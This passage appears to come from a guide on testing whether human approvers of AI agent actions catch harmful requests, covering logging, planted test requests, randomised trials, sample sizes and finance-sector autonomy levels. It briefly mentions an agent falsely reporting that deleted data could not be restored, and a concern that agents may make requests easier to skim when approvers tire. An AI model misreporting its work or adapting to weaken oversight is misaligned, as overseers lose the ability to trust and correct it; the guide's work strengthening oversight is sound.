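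A customer could also save an address in the short gap between checking these facts and deleting the column. The program can prevent this by locking the table so that nothing can write to it between the check and the deletion. This briefly delays customers, which is one reason to keep the final check short.

If the check fails, the new request should show what changed. A message like "You approved this at 9:00. Since then, the checkout has started using the old column" lets the developer decide without reading everything again. The program shouldn't reuse the old approval, even if the change looks small.

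UT Austin recommends following up after the action by recording who approved what and checking the real result instead of relying on the agent's report. In the SaaStr case, the agent told the user that the data could not be restored, but the restore worked.

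## Testing an approval step in use

To find out whether setting affects the quality of its own approvers' decisions, a team needs to record who approved each action and what the action then did. It also needs to include some requests with known right answers and choose the setting for each request at random.

### What to log

| What to record | What it helps with | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
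| Device | Finding out how often people answer by phone | Recording where the request went instead of where the approver answered it |
| Hour | Finding answers given at night | Using the server's clock instead of the approver's local time |
| Time since the approver's last request | Telling a long run of requests from a sudden interruption | Leaving out requests from other agents |
| Queue length | Seeing when waiting requests put pressure on the approver | Counting the queue when the agent asks, not when the approver starts reading |
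| Reading time | Finding answers too quick for the amount of text | Starting the clock when the phone buzzes |
| Answer | Calculating approval and refusal rates | Counting "can't check this now" as a refusal |
| Later outcome | Finding bad sign-offs | Forgetting that a refused action has no outcome |

The log should also keep the exact text on the approver's screen and note whether they opened the script. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking similar measures and setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

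If people save riskier requests for their desks, even a complete log can't show whether phones make them worse at approving. This sorting distorts both the recorded outcomes and the detection rates. Suppose the shop's developers answer 1,000 requests on phones, 10 of them harmful, and 1,000 at their desks, 30 of them harmful, and catch 80% of the harmful ones in each setting. The log will eventually show 2 bad sign-offs from phones and 6 from desks, so phones will look three times as safe. Comparing only migrations helps a little, but developers can still save the harder migrations for their desks, and the log may not distinguish those from the easy ones.

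### Planting requests with known answers

Seeded requests solve part of this problem because the team knows which ones an approver should refuse. The shop could create one like this:

1. A developer who knows the database writes a harmful request, such as a migration that loses the second line of some addresses.
2. A colleague reviews it with plenty of time, using only what an approver could see or look up. If the colleague can't find the fault, the shop shouldn't use the test.
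3. The program places the request among real ones. The test has no login details for the live database, and the program discards any approval, so two separate safeguards stop the action.
4. The program records the answer and tells the approver that the request was a test. Otherwise, the approver might warn colleagues about a problem that doesn't exist.

Teams can also replay near misses from their own records. Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge these cases with enough time and resources, then comparing their answers with what approvers catch under a normal workload.

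Some seeded requests should be harmless. If approvers refuse these more often than real harmless requests, something about the seeded requests probably looks suspicious.

Airports have used a similar method, called threat image projection, for years. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The scores predicted how well officers did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

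This is good evidence that seeded tests can measure real detection, although it comes from one airport. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another. Approving an agent's action also depends more on context than screening bags does, since a gun is prohibited in any passenger's bag but deleting a column is harmful only in some circumstances.

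Researchers have also used the airport method to study working conditions. The dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a four-month field study of officers' time on task and workload.

### Assigning the setting at random

In a trial, the program randomly sends each request to the approver's phone or computer. It should do this for real requests as well as seeded tests, because approvers would soon notice if only the tests arrived in an unusual way.

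The shop first has to decide what it wants to learn. It can test whether the phone itself matters by running the trial while developers are at their desks with both devices within reach. It can test whether holding requests for the desk is a good rule by sending half to the phone immediately and keeping the other half until the developer is back at a computer. Because the second trial combines the effects of the screen, the place and whatever else the developer is doing, it can show which rule works better but not why.

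Timing works the same way. The program shows half the requests immediately and holds the rest until the developer commits some work or opens the agent's window.

The shop should leave out urgent requests and any real action it already considers too dangerous to approve by phone. It should also leave the same kinds of action out of the tests, because a developer who never normally sees them on a phone would guess they were fake.

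The analysis should compare requests by the setting the program assigned, even if the approver answered somewhere else. A developer who gets a difficult request on the phone may wait and open it on the computer. Counting that answer as a computer answer would shift difficult requests into the computer group, an imbalance that random assignment was meant to prevent.

### How many seeded requests a trial needs

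Suppose approvers catch 80% of harmful seeded requests on a computer, and the shop wants to be able to detect a fall to 65% on a phone. The number of harmful seeded requests needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the setting makes no difference. It is the value for a two-sided test, which allows for the phone being either worse or better. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

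The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Here it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.3875. The difference between the rates is 0.15, which is 0.0225 when squared. So

n = 7.85 × 0.3875 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 135

Smaller differences take far more tests to detect. A fall from 80% to 75% would need about 1,090 per group. With only 30 per group, the trial would have about a one in four chance of detecting even the 15-point fall, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very little evidence that the setting has no effect.

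The figure of 135 assumes that every answer comes from a different person. In practice, each approver answers several tests, and a careful person tends to be careful on all of them. Twenty answers from one developer therefore say less about approvers in general than one answer from each of 20 developers. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tests per approver and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With 20 tests each and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The trial then needs 135 × 2.9, or about 390 seeded requests per group. That means about 20 approvers in each group and 40 altogether.

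Nobody has measured this correlation for agent approvals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, so real differences between officers accounted for 70% of the variation in scores and chance for the rest. This implies a correlation of about 0.02, which would bring the sample below 200 per group. But airport officers go through the same selection and training, while approvers' skills vary more, so 0.1 is a sensible, cautious figure.

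Testing the same people in both settings reduces the number, because each approver's general level of care affects both results and cancels out when the shop compares them. If using a phone affects everyone about equally, the multiplier falls from 2.9 to 1 − ρ, or 0.9. If it affects some people much more than others, less cancels out. The last row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between how careful people are on a computer and on a phone, relative to their colleagues.

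| Design, with 20 tests per approver | Tests needed per setting | Approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Each person uses one device | About 390 | 40 |
| Each person uses both, with a similar effect on everyone | About 122 | 13 |
| Each person uses both, with different effects on different people | About 190 | 19 |

A real trial should include a few more people than this, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are small. It should also mix the settings from request to request or day to day, since habits can carry over, as they did in the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues.

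Seeded requests also differ in difficulty, sometimes more than their writers expect. When Dissanayake and colleagues piloted their programming tasks, they didn't see how much harder some defects were to find than others. The shop can give half of its approvers test A on the phone and test B on the computer, and the other half the reverse. It should replace any test that nearly everyone catches or nearly everyone misses, because it can't learn much about the setting from such a test.

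The trial needs to measure false refusals too. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% takes about 750 harmless requests per group, before correcting for repeated answers. Real requests will usually include enough harmless ones, but someone has to check whether each refusal was justified.

At the airport, the software aimed to add a test image to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an approver would see 20 tests in about 690 requests, which takes 17 working days at 40 requests a day. With three approvers, the shop would need about 70 working days even if each used both devices, and it would learn only about those three people. A team that small may do better to adopt the more cautious rule and spend its time improving the requests.

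### Warning signs proposed in 2026

Some teams will want a way to check an approval step that is earlier or cheaper than a trial. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight depends on, and list signs that this is happening.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | The requests have become clearer |
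| Reviews don't get longer as the agent's work gets more complex | The program now checks the complex parts |
| The approver disagrees with the agent less often | The agent has improved |
| The approver stops asking for more information, even when the stakes rise | The request already includes it |
| The approver misses planted errors | The tests are unfair or unrealistic |

Only the last sign has real validation, which comes from airports. Mitchell and colleagues label the sign about asking for information as their own new proposal. For the sign about disagreement, they cite Ancker and colleagues' study of New York clinicians, which didn't check whether the clinicians' responses were right and found little evidence of a steady decline.

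The evidence on review time is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues linked shorter reviews to missed defects, but the new display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people faster without making them noticeably less accurate. A sudden fall in review time is a good reason to look more closely at the reviews, particularly if the requests haven't changed.

Counting the approver's checks is less useful because the count can stay the same while the approver's work improves. In the programming experiment, participants did some extra checking on just over 90% of the silent defects in both rounds, yet they fixed far more of them in the second. The difference was in what they checked. The share of cases with a check aimed at a plausible problem rose from 50% to 63%, although that increase could be due to chance.

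Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the agent's messages. If they become more confident or easier to skim when the approver shows signs of tiredness, the agent may be adapting to weak oversight. They worry that developers could train an agent on approvals from tired people and so reward it for requests that discourage careful reading. This proposal is also new and untested.

### Proof of human approval in finance

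Banks may eventually have to show outsiders that their approvers really review what agents do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent a bank uses, stating what the agent may do, where it may work, how independently it acts and what controls contain it. The proposal is a working draft from a group that includes a former head of the US national bank regulator.

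The draft defines five levels of independence, from T0 to T4. At T2, the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every important action and can see exactly what each one will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard.

A bank can't classify an agent as T2 just because the software requires approval. It also has to show how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows the affected resource and the consequence. Reviewers then judge the quality of a sample of decisions. Finally, the bank plants incorrect proposals, blocks them from taking effect, and measures how many the approvers catch. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as T3.

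This rule is sensible because it classifies the agent by how much checking people actually do. But edit and rejection rates have the same weakness as approval rates, and only the planted proposals directly measure how many bad requests approvers stop.

The draft doesn't set pass marks. Hsu and colleagues say the thresholds need testing in real use, and they list as an open question whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual real cases. The list of evidence also leaves out the approver's device, place and hour. A bank could pass with answers given in the office during the day while its staff approve most risky actions on their phones at night, so the bank should report results for each common setting.

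Time also limits testing, because the draft's example documents are valid for one month, or less if the agent changes materially. At the airport's rate, an approver who gets 40 requests each working day would see only about 24 tests in a month. Ten approvers would see about 240 in total, enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about nine percentage points, assuming the same correlation of 0.1.

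### What can go wrong with seeded requests

**Approvers may learn to spot the tests.** *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found telltale visual flaws in one in six test images, though the flaws had only a small effect on detection. A fake migration could have similar flaws, such as a number out of sequence or no earlier work by the agent. Approvers may also tell colleagues about a memorable test, so it may work only once. The airport replaced at least 10% of the roughly 1,000 images in each library every year, but a small team will probably need to replace its tests sooner.

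**Adding tests changes the detection rate they measure.** According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, officers detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Test images make threats more common and give officers feedback they would otherwise rarely get. If 5 in 1,000 of the shop's real requests are harmful, adding 30 harmful tests raises the share from 0.5% to about 3.4%, so the measured detection rate will probably be higher than it would be without tests. The comparison between phone and computer is still fair if both groups get the same share of tests, but a good score isn't a reason for the shop to stop testing.

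A much higher test rate would make the results less realistic and add to the workload. At 40 requests a day, the airport's rate adds about one test. Running 20 tests in one day would raise the total by half, to 60 requests, and in Turan's model each request beyond a person's capacity makes them less reliable.

**Approvers may lose trust.** After seeing their results, one participant in the programming experiment said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions", and then checked more thoroughly. This is a good outcome in a laboratory, but at work, someone who suspects a trap might refuse an urgent repair or blame the agent for a harmful request that a colleague wrote. Telling approvers in advance that tests exist, and identifying each test soon after they answer, should reduce both problems. The airport's officers knew about the tests and got immediate feedback.

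**The records can become a way to monitor staff.** A log of when people answer, how quickly and on what device also shows when they were awake and whether they were at their desks. Mitchell and colleagues call this workplace surveillance and warn that employers could use it to judge performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency for a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to improve their score. A developer who knows that fast answers look bad can leave the request open while doing something else. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people.

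EU rules require extra training for airport officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. Buser and colleagues say that a test with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. On their figures, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 tests per person, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 400. Twenty tests would give a reliability of only about 0.3, so most of the difference between two developers' scores would be luck. The shop should therefore use its trial to choose settings for the whole team, keep individual scores away from managers, and delete the names after the analysis.
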